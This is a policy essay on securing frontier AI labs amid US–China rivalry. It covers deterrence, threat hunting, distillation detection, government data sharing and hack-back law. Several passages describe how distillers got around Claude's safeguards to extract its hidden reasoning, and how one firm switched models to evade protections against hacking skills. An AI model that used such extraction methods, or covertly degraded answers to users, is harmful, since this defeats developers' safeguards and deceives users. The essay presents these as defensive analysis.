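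Forts have raised a similar problem because they can free soldiers for use elsewhere, as the Spanish delegation pointed out at Geneva. Jervis gives the example of Germany in 1936, when Hitler sent troops into the Rhineland, the region along the French border where the peace treaties had banned them, and prepared to fortify it. Once the forts were up, France could no longer protect Poland or Czechoslovakia by threatening to invade Germany. Winston Churchill correctly warned the House of Commons that April that the forts would change the whole outlook for central Europe. Similarly, a government that knows nobody can copy its best AI models may be more willing to build them into its armed forces or to bargain harder over unrelated issues.

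The Cold War is a closer comparison. Each superpower deterred attack by keeping enough nuclear missiles to destroy the other's cities in retaliation. Hardened silos protected those missiles without weakening the other side's ability to retaliate, so both sides could build them without much danger. Missile defences around cities were more dangerous, even though an interceptor can't destroy anything on the ground, because a state that could shoot down the other's missiles might think it could attack first and survive. In 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, still told reporters in London that defensive missiles saved lives and did not cause an arms race, but five years later his government signed a treaty that limited each side to two defended sites with 100 interceptors each.

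In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang give a reason to fear that a secure AI lab is more like a missile defence than a silo. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They argue that no great power would let a rival acquire AI capable enough to dominate everyone else. The threatened state would sabotage the project first. It might begin by spying and covertly spoiling a model's training, go on to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and finally bomb the data centres. Since every state would expect this, none would make an all-out bid for dominance. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this arrangement "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and think it already describes the position of the AI powers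 fairly well.

If that is right, a lab that no foreign service can sabotage removes the check on its own government. Any measure that makes the lab's work harder to sabotage also makes it harder for a frightened rival to stop. In the SL5 draft, Thiergart and colleagues consider the risk from the lab's side. They write that foreign states have strong incentives either to acquire AI that can automate AI research or to prevent their rivals from acquiring it, and they want to protect labs against both.

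In practice, a lab that guards against theft would end up guarding against sabotage too, even though the two are different problems. Some measures address only theft, such as a cap on outgoing data, which keeps the weights in but doesn't keep corrupted training data out. Thiergart and colleagues also let the choice of building rules depend on whether the lab is worried only about theft of weights and keys or about sabotage as well. But an isolated network hampers both thieves and saboteurs, and no company would leave its most expensive product open to tampering just to make the Chinese government more comfortable, since criminals and disloyal employees could use the same opening.

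A better reply is that even a perfect SL5 lab would be vulnerable to the more violent kinds of sabotage. Armed guards and shielded racks do not stop a missile, and a data centre depends on electricity, cooling water and new chips from outside. A rival could still hold the project back, but not quietly. That is only partly comforting, because a state that could once have delayed a project by corrupting some files might now have to choose between doing nothing and bombing a building on American soil.

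Weak security could also alarm a rival. A model that Chinese spies can steal may also fall into the hands of terrorists or a third government, and China would not be safe from them. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want labs to keep their weights from such actors, even though their scheme relies on great powers being able to sabotage one another. This argument is strongest for SL3, which is meant to stop criminals and insiders. It offers little reason for a rival to welcome SL5, whose extra protection is aimed mainly at the most capable states, including China.

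This also depends on whether a lead in AI could be decisive. If AI provides something like a better aircraft or a more productive economy, a rival that can no longer steal or sabotage it loses money and prestige, and the lab resembles a silo. If the first to automate AI research can leave everyone else behind permanently, the comparison with missile defence holds. Nobody knows which is true, and a cautious government will plan for the second possibility.

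### The cost of secrecy

A secure lab is also harder to see into. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman discuss this tradeoff between transparency and security in *The Manhattan Trap*, a paper arguing that a race to build AI far beyond human ability would defeat its own purpose. States that want to restrain a race must show each other enough to prove that they are keeping their promises, but what they show may also help the other side steal secrets or plan an attack. As the secrets become more valuable, each side can safely show less.

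The security benchmarks strongly favour secrecy. At the upper levels, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would have the lab review what its researchers publish and regulate what they post on social media. RAND also wants a lab at SL4 to treat important details of its weight security as sensitive information. This is sensible, since those details could help an attacker. But it means the lab is not supposed to discuss its most harmless measures, which a rival could most easily accept as protection.

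Commercial pressure limits some of this secrecy. Companies release models, boast about test results and raise money on promises of progress, so a rival can follow roughly how far they have come. The rival will learn less this way if the most important models stay inside the lab, as Thiergart and colleagues expect. They see SL5 as mainly for a lab close to fully automating its own research, which would earn more by using its best models to develop new ones than by selling access to them.

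A lab that switched to SL5 would therefore reveal something to an attentive rival, whether it wanted to or not. Within about six months, researchers would stop publishing, windowless buildings would fill up and staff would stop travelling. A Chinese analyst who had read the draft standard would know what kind of breakthrough it was written for. But the analyst would have trouble deciding what the change meant, as European governments did before 1914 when a neighbour called up its reserves, because even a state that only feared an attack had to call them up. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach SL5. Such an effort would protect American models better than the companies can by themselves, but it would also strengthen the signal by putting the government's name on it.

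Labs could weaken the signal that the strictest measures send by adopting them early and gradually, before they had anything that needed them. But this would slow their research for years to reassure a rival, and few companies in a race will accept that. It helps a little that some of the preparation has to start early anyway, because the buildings and chips take so long to produce.

A concrete wall in Virginia does not threaten anyone in China, but it gives China no reason to feel reassured either. Chinese officials who worry about American AI worry about what the models will be able to do and what Washington will do with them. Even if they knew everything about the guards, the cable and the two keys, they would not know either of these things.

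## When does watching for intruders and misuse become intelligence-gathering?

A wall or a data cap protects a lab without collecting anything about foreigners. But a lab must also look for people who get past its defences or abuse its models, and in doing so it learns something about them. Security specialists often call this work "threat hunting", and a common claim is that threat hunting looks offensive to a rival. The claim is hard to assess because the phrase covers several activities. A lab can search its own network for hidden intruders, study hackers through data that it buys or that others share, or scan the public internet for their servers. It can also monitor its own customers and pass its findings to an intelligence agency. (Entering the attackers' machines is a different matter, and so are military hunts on an ally's network.)

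The six questions give different answers for each activity.

| | **Searching its own network** | **Studying attackers** | **Scanning the internet** | **Monitoring customers** | **Passing findings on** |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Whose systems?** | The lab's | Mostly those of victims who agreed | Strangers' machines, from outside | The lab's | The lab's, then the agency's |
| **What information?** | Traces of intruders | Hackers' tools, servers and habits | Which machines answer, and how | Accounts, payments and prompts | Whatever the lab sends |
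| **Could it do damage?** | No | No | Not without a further step | Only through doctored answers | It could guide an intrusion |
| **Hidden from the system's owner?** | No | No | No | No, though customers may not know | No |
| **Who runs it?** | The lab | The lab and security companies | The lab or a scanning company | The lab | The lab and the agency |
| **What can the rival see?** | Almost nothing | Published reports | The requests that reach it | Bans and published reports | Only what the agency publishes |

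### Searching one's own network

Internal threat hunting means searching one's own network for intruders whom automatic alarms have missed. The hunter starts by guessing how an intruder would behave. For example, a spy who has stolen an engineer's password would probably log in at odd hours, open folders the engineer never uses, and collect copies in one place before sending them out. The hunter looks for this pattern in the lab's records of logins, opened files, running programs and outgoing connections. Some matches will have innocent explanations, such as an engineer working from Tokyo. The hunter traces the rest from machine to machine. If there is an intruder, the lab shuts them out and sets up an automatic alarm for that pattern.

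The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has described how poor monitoring let intruders stay unnoticed in an American government agency's network for three weeks. One server had raised an alert that nobody saw, and another had no protective software.

Threat hunting does not look offensive, because all the information comes from the lab's own machines, most of it concerns the lab's own staff, and nothing the hunter does reaches a foreign network. American agencies treat such searches as ordinary good practice. In an advisory on Russian state hackers, summarised by PubKGroup, they told the defenders of critical infrastructure to "conduct proactive threat hunting". An American waterworks that searches its own computers gives Russia reason for concern only if Russian hackers are already in them.

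A hunt can still find information a spy would want, such as a server address like the one that started the BYZANTINE RAPTOR operation, but a lab that only blocks the address has not spied on anyone.

### Studying attackers and scanning for them

Threat intelligence is information about who attacks, with what tools and from which servers. A lab can get most of it without any contact with the attackers. A security company collects suspicious files from its customers' computers and compares their code with older samples. It also notes which servers the files contact and what hours the attackers seem to work, then groups similar attacks under an invented name. The lab buys the resulting list of warning signs and checks its own records for them.

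Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a threat report from September, lists the web domains, one network address and the app names used by a company in China that ran more than 20 fake dating apps. In two weeks the company's AI personas talked to at least 25,000 people. Anthropic also gave Apple and Google further details privately. This information is enough for other companies to recognise the network, but it includes little about the people behind it. A lab that also profiled a foreign hacking unit would be gathering intelligence. This would look like espionage rather than preparation for an attack, because knowing the unit's habits is not enough to damage its network.

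Scanning looks a little more like preparation for attack. A computer sends a short request to one internet address after another and records the replies. Some hacking tools reply in a recognisable way, and hackers often reuse the same digital certificate, so the records can reveal hackers' servers that no victim has reported yet. The scanner doesn't break into anything, because machines on the public internet reply to requests from strangers. But attackers scan too, as the Russian espionage group in Anthropic's report did with the email and remote-access systems of more than two dozen Ukrainian government organisations.

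A Chinese ministry that receives a network request from an American lab can't tell whether the lab is looking for hackers or for a weak spot. The ministry has little reason for alarm, because criminals, researchers and companies send such requests all day. Some companies scan the whole internet and sell the results, so a lab can buy those instead of sending its own requests to China. The ministry should worry if whoever is scanning then tries a password or tests whether they can exploit a software flaw, because that is the start of an intrusion.

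### How a lab catches distillation

Monitoring customers is harder to classify. It takes place on the lab's own computers, but the text belongs to customers, some of them foreign officials. The best reason to do it is to detect distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the lab's outputs. The rival opens accounts, asks millions of questions and saves the answers, so it doesn't need to break in. Anthropic does not offer its Claude models in China, so Chinese labs mostly reach them through resellers called "transfer stations", which create thousands of accounts with false identities and stolen payment cards.

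A lab can often identify a distiller from metadata, the records about traffic, without reading any conversations. Most new customers try a few things and stop for the night, but a distiller's account may run at its limit from the first hour or send a whole company's traffic through one personal subscription. Many accounts may also share a network address or a supply of disposable email addresses.

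Prompts provide stronger evidence. A model like Claude works through a hard problem in written steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. These steps are very good training material, so Anthropic now shows users only a summary. Distillers try to recover the full text. Alibaba's operators added the same instruction to every request, telling Claude to write its reasoning between tags. Another company asked Claude to translate its earlier reasoning into other languages. One lab tried more than 12,000 requests, each with a different trick, and built a larger campaign on the few that worked.

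Moonshot AI, the Beijing company that makes the Kimi models, used a subtler method to extract Claude's hidden reasoning. Claude's answers came with a code that Anthropic's systems could use to look up the reasoning later. Moonshot saved the code, opened a new session and got Claude to turn the code back into text. Anthropic trained software to recognise extraction attempts. An ordinary customer may ask once how Claude reached an answer, but has no reason to repeat the same request a million times.

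The lab then tries to work out who is behind the accounts, because banning them one at a time achieves little. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another pool. Anthropic therefore tries to trace suspicious accounts to one organisation and act against all of them together. The lab has a good defensive reason to do this, but it is also doing the work of an intelligence analyst.

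### What the labs reported in 2026

The American labs made their accusations public in February. OpenAI told a House committee on China that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions to harvest its models' outputs, and Google described similar attempts against Gemini, according to Just Security. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In June, according to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of holding another 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June.

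By September the numbers were much larger. Anthropic's threat report covered seven Chinese labs and gave totals for five. The totals cover such different periods that daily averages are easier to compare.

| **Lab** | **Exchanges** | **Period in 2026** | **Average per day** |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | About 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | About 860,000 |
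| Moonshot AI | Over 23 million | May to July | About 250,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | About 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | About 20,000 |

Anthropic also accused SenseTime of training on transcripts bought from resellers, and MiniMax of running a reseller of its own through a shell company.

Only Anthropic holds the records behind these figures, and it competes with the companies it accuses. It also had to decide which accounts belonged to whom, which is difficult when several labs use the same resellers. Some of Alibaba's accounts turned out to carry requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Still, the descriptions of the methods are detailed, and it is hard to think of an innocent explanation for a pipeline that strips out Claude's hidden reasoning.

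### Secrets that arrived uninvited

Some of these exchanges were unrelated to training. According to Anthropic, Moonshot was forwarding some customers' requests to Claude and passing off the answers as Kimi's. In one ten-day period, it relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. The customers did not know their requests were going to an American company.

One customer, whom Anthropic judged likely to be affiliated with the People's Liberation Army, submitted data from hundreds of surveillance cameras in Chengdu, some of them outside military facilities, and wanted to know whether a particular person was behaving abnormally. Another customer, an engineer working on a system for a state-owned company, revealed valid login details for several large Chinese firms. DeepSeek also forwarded requests, which showed Anthropic a Chinese police project for comparing people's movements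 with police records, and valid credentials for the database of a Russian agency tied to the defence ministry.

The Chinese companies sent Anthropic this information without being asked, and Anthropic did not break into anything to get it. But the NSA would have been glad to have it, and might have needed an intrusion like the one in the BYZANTINE RAPTOR case. So the case is reassuring if we ask whose systems are involved, but alarming if we ask what information the lab collects. The Russian credentials are the most worrying item, since anyone who received them could have used them to log in.

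To stop Moonshot, Anthropic needed to know that the requests came from Moonshot, but not whom somebody in Chengdu was following. A lab moves from protecting itself to gathering intelligence when it files such material instead of discarding it, whatever its reason for looking in the first place. Anthropic wrote that it had shared intelligence with authorities "where appropriate", which leaves a Chinese official to guess whether that included the data from Chengdu.

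Monitoring also becomes more suspicious when part of it runs on the customer's computer. *Did Anthropic secretly monitor Chinese Claude Code users?* (2026), a ChinaTechNews report from July, describes a Reddit user's claim about Anthropic's programming tool. The user said that Claude Code noted a computer's time zone, its use of a proxy and possible links to AI labs, and hid these details in the text it sent to Anthropic. A check posted on the code-sharing site GitHub reportedly confirmed this for three versions. If the allegation is true, Anthropic collected very little, and for an obvious defensive purpose, since a Chinese time zone behind a foreign proxy suggests a reseller. But the feature ran on machines that Anthropic did not own and depended on their owners not noticing it, and the developer who reported it called it spyware. A decoy weights file that reports its location also runs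 secretly on someone else's computer, but only a thief would open it.

### The September advisory

On 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI made the labs' complaint an official American finding when they published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. They called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and said it was happening "likely with Chinese government awareness".

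The agencies listed 12 American models that DeepSeek had copied from and 18 that Moonshot had, along with the skills each company was after. They reported that MiniMax had used Claude Code for its own programming and had tried to trick it into believing it was a MiniMax product. They considered DeepSeek's famous training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it left out the cost of the distilled data. According to Pogorelec (2026), in *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns*, the agencies said that the companies spread their requests over pools of premium accounts, and that central systems chose a path for each request based on availability and remaining quota.

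Some of the details do not hold up. The agencies dated DeepSeek's copying for its R1 and V3 models to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but their list for DeepSeek includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released the following month. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gives away. These errors do not clear the companies, but they are a reason to want the records behind the lists, which outsiders cannot check.

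The claim about the Chinese government is weaker than the rest. In American intelligence writing, "likely" normally means a probability of 55 to 80 percent, and a government can be aware of a practice without ordering it. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* interprets the agencies as saying that Beijing tacitly encourages distillation but does not direct it. A list of copied models cannot show what an official in Beijing knew, so the agencies may have reasoned from the scale of the activity or used secret sources.

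They advised American labs to look for suspicious prompts, accounts and networks, including new accounts that immediately run at full volume. They also advised labs to compare findings with other labs, cloud companies and resellers, since the distillers spread their requests so that no single company sees the whole campaign. Finally, they recommended that labs "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers to make the answers less useful for training.

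Altering answers, as the agencies advise, comes closest to an attack. The lab changes only what its own computers send out, and nobody has a right to good answers from an account opened with a stolen card. But the method works only if the recipient doesn't notice, and its effects appear later, in somebody else's model. A vaguer answer only wastes the distiller's money. A lab that went further and planted security flaws in the code it supplied would sabotage every product built on the copied model. The agencies recommended only vaguer answers, but a Chinese company can't easily tell whether the changes it receives are more harmful, and it now knows that the NSA favours altering answers. Honest customers whom the lab wrongly suspects would also get worse answers. Anthropic's practice of summarising Claude's reasoning avoids most of these problems because the company has announced it.

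### What the advisory shows a rival

The agencies' lists contain the kind of information found in American labs' customer records. A lab knows which of its models an account used, what the account requested and how much it consumed. The lists cover models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and Anthropic says openly that it gives some of its findings to the authorities. Officials in Beijing would reasonably conclude that an American lab's customer records can feed an American intelligence assessment. This does not mean that the NSA can browse those records at will, since the labs may have handed over only summaries about a few companies they wanted to stop.

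Other details are harder to trace. The agencies described how the Chinese companies' systems switch to another route when a lab blocks one and test the answers for signs of tampering. An American lab might have learned this from prompts, because some Chinese engineers used Claude to build the distillation systems, as Anthropic says SenseTime did. The NSA might also have learned it by breaking into the companies' networks. Unless the agencies reveal their sources, a Chinese reader cannot know whether the advisory is based on customer monitoring or espionage, and cautious officials will suspect both.

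The stated purpose of the advice would not reassure Chinese officials either. Pogorelec reports that CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, urged companies to protect themselves against campaigns that "threaten to close the gap" with American firms, which is about keeping a lead. A lab takes the same steps whether it blocks distillers to protect its investment or to keep China behind, and Chinese officials mostly care that China is kept behind.

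Some American companies had also objected, before the advisory appeared. Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026) reports that in July Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, published a letter co-signed by Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face. They asked policymakers not to confuse ordinary distillation with unlawful extraction, and to address unlawful extraction through targeted legal and commercial rules. A Chinese compliance specialist told Caixin that the American labs had turned to lobbying instead of the courts because neither country's law clearly defines distillation.

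### China's reply

Beijing responded within a day. According to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026), foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning attributed China's progress in AI to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength", and the ministry urged the United States to refrain from unfounded accusations and smears. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), in the state-run Global Times, reports that the commerce ministry called the allegations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones. The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington used distillation as a pretext for suppressing Chinese companies. In July it had already said that many American companies trained on the outputs of Chinese models.

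DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to questions about the advisory. Alibaba also did not immediately respond to Anthropic's September accusation, according to a Reuters story in Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). Stan (2026) notes in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* that the foreign ministry did not address the charge against any particular company or the account of how the requests travelled.

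The commerce ministry's denial also makes its double-standard argument unnecessary, because if the companies did not distil American models, it does not matter that everyone distils. The double-standard argument is the stronger of the two, since American labs face lawsuits for training on other people's work without permission, as CyberScoop notes. But most of those lawsuits concern copyright, while the American agencies objected to false identities and evaded restrictions, which the commerce ministry did not defend.

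Both ministries treated the advisory as a move in a trade dispute, and neither is reported to have complained that American labs spy on their customers. This is only weak evidence against the fear that customer monitoring will look like espionage, because a government that complained about what the labs had seen would have to admit that Chinese companies were sending it to them. The ministries also replied the day before the release of Anthropic's report, which included the police project and the cameras in Chengdu.

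### Sharing findings

Labs have a sound reason to share what they know about attacks. Before releasing a new model, Zhipu tried to extract the hacking skills of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's most capable public model at the time. When Anthropic's safeguards spoiled the results, Zhipu's staff switched to an older Claude model and to a model from another American lab, because they thought those had weaker protections. Each lab saw only part of the campaign. The Frontier Model Forum's voluntary sharing agreement, which also covers software flaws and dangerous capabilities, lets its members combine what they have seen. Two labs that compare reseller addresses are warning each other about a shared threat, and a rival state has little to fear from that.

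The answer changes when a government joins in. The labs have voluntary channels to the US government, including one to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a civilian body that tests advanced models. The US government wants more of this sharing. A White House memorandum of April 2026 asked companies and government to share information about distillation. Chinese analysts have noticed this request, which a summary from Fudan University in Shanghai highlighted. Caixin Global reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June required government agencies to develop partnerships with companies against distillation. The September advisory also called for the government, private industry and allied nations to share information.

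Labs need the government because no company can impose sanctions or bring charges, but that does not settle how much a lab should hand over. To block a reseller, an agency or another lab needs addresses, payment patterns and the wording of the extraction prompts, not the contents of a police database. Meserole told Congress that, for efficiency, channels should carry a few meaningful signals rather than a large volume of information. This would also make the channels less useful for espionage. He asked the government to clarify what companies may exchange under antitrust and export control law, and when the public may see what they give to agencies. If the labs are unsure of the rules, a foreign government cannot know how far the sharing goes.

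Published threat reports raise a similar suspicion because they can make a lab look like a branch of American counterintelligence. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributed an operation on the company's service to a Chinese state-sponsored group. In a September 2026 report, the company gave a hacker's online handle, outlined the targets of the hacker's group, and linked the group to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for a Russian espionage group. Sabin's *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) drew attention to the many governments whose surveillance work the same report exposed.

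The reply is that publishing such knowledge is the least secretive thing a lab can do with it. Publication lets victims and other companies protect themselves, and it lets the accused government see and dispute the lab's findings. A spy service that discovered a Russian group at work would more likely keep quiet and keep watching. But publication is less reassuring about what the lab leaves out, and a report this detailed suggests that the lab has much more in its files.

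### The privacy objection

Monitoring for distillers also affects people who have done nothing wrong. A lab cannot know in advance which accounts are fraudulent, so it has to run its detection software over everybody's traffic, including that of lawyers, patients and journalists. If a lab passes some of what it finds to an intelligence agency, its customers abroad have few legal ways to object.

One answer is that a lab can start with metadata and read prompts only where the account already looks suspicious. *Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies* (2026), by the anoni.net community, describes another, from a commentary by three researchers at the Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that investigates digital spying. The researchers, who usually criticise surveillance, had studied the cases in Anthropic's report in which state-linked organisations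 and spyware vendors used Claude to build surveillance systems, some aimed at dissidents living abroad. They wanted AI companies to do more to detect such projects, refuse to help with them, disclose them and preserve the evidence.

This is a good answer to the claim that monitoring only harms privacy, since a lab that never looked at its customers' work would be helping governments hunt their critics. But it makes the problem between states worse. A lab that preserves evidence of a foreign police force's surveillance project has a file on that police force that an American court or agency may later demand. The lab can limit this risk by keeping the evidence only as long as a victim might need it, and by giving it to the victims rather than to the NSA, but Beijing can't check from outside that the lab does so.

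## What changes when a defender enters the attacker's systems?

A lab can learn a great deal about foreign hackers by watching its own network and customers, without accessing the hackers' computers. But to cut the hackers off from a server, find out what they did with a stolen file, or erase that file, somebody has to act on a machine that the hackers own or rent. The machine's owner knows that an outsider who gets into it could do much more than recover a file.

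### What American law allows

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 makes it a crime to enter a computer without authorisation, even for victims of theft. The law exempts police and intelligence agencies that have lawful authority, according to the Justice Department's Computer Crime & Intellectual Property Section. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies monitor their own networks and defend their own systems, but it doesn't let them act against an attacker's infrastructure, as Lawfare points out. So a lab that finds its weights on a foreign server may not log in and delete them, even if it has guessed the password.

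Members of Congress have tried to loosen the rule. In 2017 Representatives Tom Graves and Kyrsten Sinema introduced the Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act, the best-known of the "hack back" bills. According to Lawfare, the 2019 version would have let victims hack back for specific purposes, such as disrupting an attack or monitoring the attacker. Graves also wanted to let victims destroy their stolen files. Critics feared that companies would blame the wrong people or damage a bystander's machine. The Cipher Brief reports that neither version received a floor vote.

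Governments once issued letters of marque, which licensed private ships to capture enemy vessels. In July 2026 Senator Mike Lee proposed a bill that would let the president issue them to hackers, according to the Office of Senator Mike Lee's *Lee Bill Authorizes American Hackers to Fight Foreign Cyberattacks*. A House bill with the same aim went to the Foreign Affairs Committee that month, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 9697 (119th)* (2026).

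The Trump administration has moved faster than Congress, though not consistently. In its March 2026 national cyber strategy, it promised to "unleash the private sector" against adversary networks, as quoted by the Center for Cybersecurity Policy. Officials then denied that this meant hacking back. The national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, said he wanted companies to tell the government what they were seeing so that it could respond, according to CyberScoop's *Trump administration isn’t pushing companies to conduct cyber offense*. After a security conference that month, Defense One (2026) found that even contractors who liked the new approach were unsure where offence ended and defence began.

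Five months later, on 12 August, President Trump went further by signing the White House memorandum *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026). It allows vetted companies to secretly enter foreign criminals' computers and disrupt or destroy what they find there. Officials from the Justice Department and the Department of Homeland Security must approve each operation in writing and supervise it. They may not approve anything likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or to count as a use of force under international law.

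The programme targets criminal groups, so it would not let a company pursue officers of China's Ministry of State Security. But it excludes only groups that are an institutional part of a foreign government or work wholly under its direction, and officials are to assume that a group is neither unless clear intelligence shows otherwise. Nikita Shah and Emily Harding write in CSIS's *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime* that the memorandum forbids operations against state-associated groups, but its wording is narrower than that. Chinese hackers who work partly for the state and partly for themselves could well be lawful targets under that wording, at least until someone proved who was directing them.

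An AI lab could prompt an operation without joining the programme. It could pass what it knew about an attack to a participating company, which could then propose a response to the government. But the programme may stay small. *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that in mid-October the government was still looking for people to run it and had not settled how to pay or protect the companies. Bailey (2026), in *The Clear, the Muddy, and the Insoluble*, doubts that executives of the largest firms will accept such ill-defined risks. Obama's Justice Department had earlier found a way to approve hacking back, but companies were afraid to use it, according to RUSI's *Brief, Bold and Beautiful*.

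Even a small programme makes an intrusion harder for a rival to interpret. A Chinese official who traced one to an American security firm used to have some reason to think the firm had broken the law or was working on an ordinary government contract. Now the firm may also have chosen the target itself, perhaps on a tip from a lab, and then got official approval.

### Seizing servers through a court

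A company that isn't allowed to break into an attacker's server can sometimes take over its web address. Malicious software often uses such an address to reach the hackers who control it, and American companies administer many of these addresses, so an American judge can order those companies to hand one over. In December 2021 a federal court in Virginia let Microsoft take control of 42 websites that a Chinese espionage group, which Microsoft called Nickel, was using to attack organisations in 29 countries. Infected computers that tried to connect to the hackers then reached Microsoft instead. Microsoft said that Nickel would continue hacking in other ways but had lost an important part of its infrastructure.

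Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit, which specialises in such cases, brought the suit. Shah and Harding note that Google recently set up a disruption unit too. The FBI can seize servers in the United States with a warrant and often asks foreign police to do the same in their countries.

A rival can easily interpret a seizure, because nobody has to enter the hackers' machines and the court papers show who acted and why. Microsoft did learn which computers had been reporting to Nickel, which is a kind of intelligence, but Nickel already had that list and the victims needed it more.

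### Hunting on an ally's network

In a hunt-forward operation, a team from US Cyber Command searches an ally's network for intruders at the ally's invitation. Because the owner consents, the search does not violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and a private firm could do the same work under contract. One team went to Ukraine in December 2021, grew to about 40 people, and searched important networks alongside Ukrainian specialists. It left shortly before the Russian invasion in February 2022. The team's work gave both countries an early look at the tools Russia was using, though it did not prevent a destructive attack on Ukrainian government computers in January 2022.

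Chinese officials object to American cyber teams abroad, even though hunt forward teams stay out of the rival's systems and their operations should be among the easier ones to accept. *Beijing speaks out against US' cyber deployments* (Zhou, 2023) reports that in August 2023 the Chinese foreign ministry accused Washington of sending cyber forces into China's neighbours "in the name of capacity-building". The ministry said that this was no different from deploying intermediate-range missiles and anti-missile systems, and that the host countries were unknowingly becoming a beachhead for attacks on China. It did not use the term "hunt forward", but its description fits few other operations.

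The comparison with intermediate-range missiles is exaggerated, because a team searching government computers in another capital cannot destroy anything in China. The comparison with anti-missile systems is better, because a hunt-forward team can expose and spoil years of Chinese spying on the host, and it takes home samples of Chinese tools that help protect American networks. The ministry also had reason to ask what else the team might do, since the United States has spied on its allies, and the ministry made its statement after WikiLeaks published claims about American spying on Japan.

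Cyber Command also carries out attacks. In June 2022 its commander, Paul Nakasone, said that it had conducted offensive, defensive and information operations in support of Ukraine. A rival that hears this can't be confident that a visiting team is purely defensive.

### Watching from inside

Covert entry is the first step on this scale that requires an intrusion. In the United States, it is a job for intelligence agencies, the military and the FBI, and now also for companies in the August programme if the target is a criminal group.

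The NSA's BYZANTINE CANDOR operation is one example of such access directly helping defenders, but the clearest public case is Dutch. In 2014 hackers from the Dutch intelligence service, the AIVD, got into the network of Cozy Bear, a Russian espionage group working from a university building in Moscow. According to the newspaper *de Volkskrant*, which broke the story in 2018, the Dutch saw the group attacking the US State Department that November and warned the Americans. With the AIVD's help, the defenders drove the intruders out in about a day. The AIVD also got into a security camera near the group's office and compared visitors' faces with those of known Russian spies.

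The warning was about as purely defensive as intelligence can be. The camera is harder to classify. Knowing who worked for Cozy Bear helped to establish which Russian agency was responsible, which matters for sanctions or a diplomatic protest, but network administrators can't use faces to block an attack. The warning and the images both came from one intrusion, and a Russian investigator who found it could not have told which the Dutch had come for.

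American policy adds to the difficulty. Trump's August memorandum defines a "Cyber Surveillance Operation" as entering a system without permission, and with the intent to remain undetected, in order to collect information. This expressly includes information for later operations that disrupt or destroy. The definition applies only to that programme, and so only to criminals, but a Chinese official who read it would see written confirmation from the US government that a quiet intruder may be preparing an attack.

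Governments that find an intruder in their systems tend to assume the intruder is preparing an attack, whatever the intruder intends. During Moonlight Maze, Richard Clarke, then a senior national security official, called the Russian spying pre-war reconnaissance, as Buchanan recalled in an interview with Defense One. In October 2025 China's Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of breaking into the National Time Service Center, which keeps the country's standard time. The alleged theft of data from employees' phones is spying, but the ministry also described the tools as cyberattack weapons and stressed how much of the economy depends on accurate time. Fortune (2025) reported that the ministry had told the centre how to remove the risk, and that it complained that the United States "is accusing others of what it does itself".

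### Deleting files and disrupting machines

Deleting software from a system requires the same access as monitoring it, plus a decision to use that access to make changes. The FBI can get a warrant to delete malicious software from computers in the United States. In January 2025 the Justice Department announced that the FBI had removed a Chinese espionage tool called PlugX from about 4,200 American computers. French police had gained control of a server that sent commands to the tool, and the tool had a built-in command to delete itself. Abroad, Cyber Command or the intelligence agencies normally handle deletion.

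No American agency has publicly described breaking into a foreign state's computers to erase stolen files. The nearest well-documented case is Operation Glowing Symphony, which Cyber Command launched against the Islamic State's propaganda network in November 2016. Its operators took over administrators' accounts, deleted videos and other files, and locked the owners out. Some of the servers were in allied countries, including Germany, and American officials argued at length about whether to tell the host governments first. In 2017 the New York Times reported that the group had restored much of the material or moved it to other servers, but officers who took part later said the network never fully recovered, mainly because they kept going back into it.

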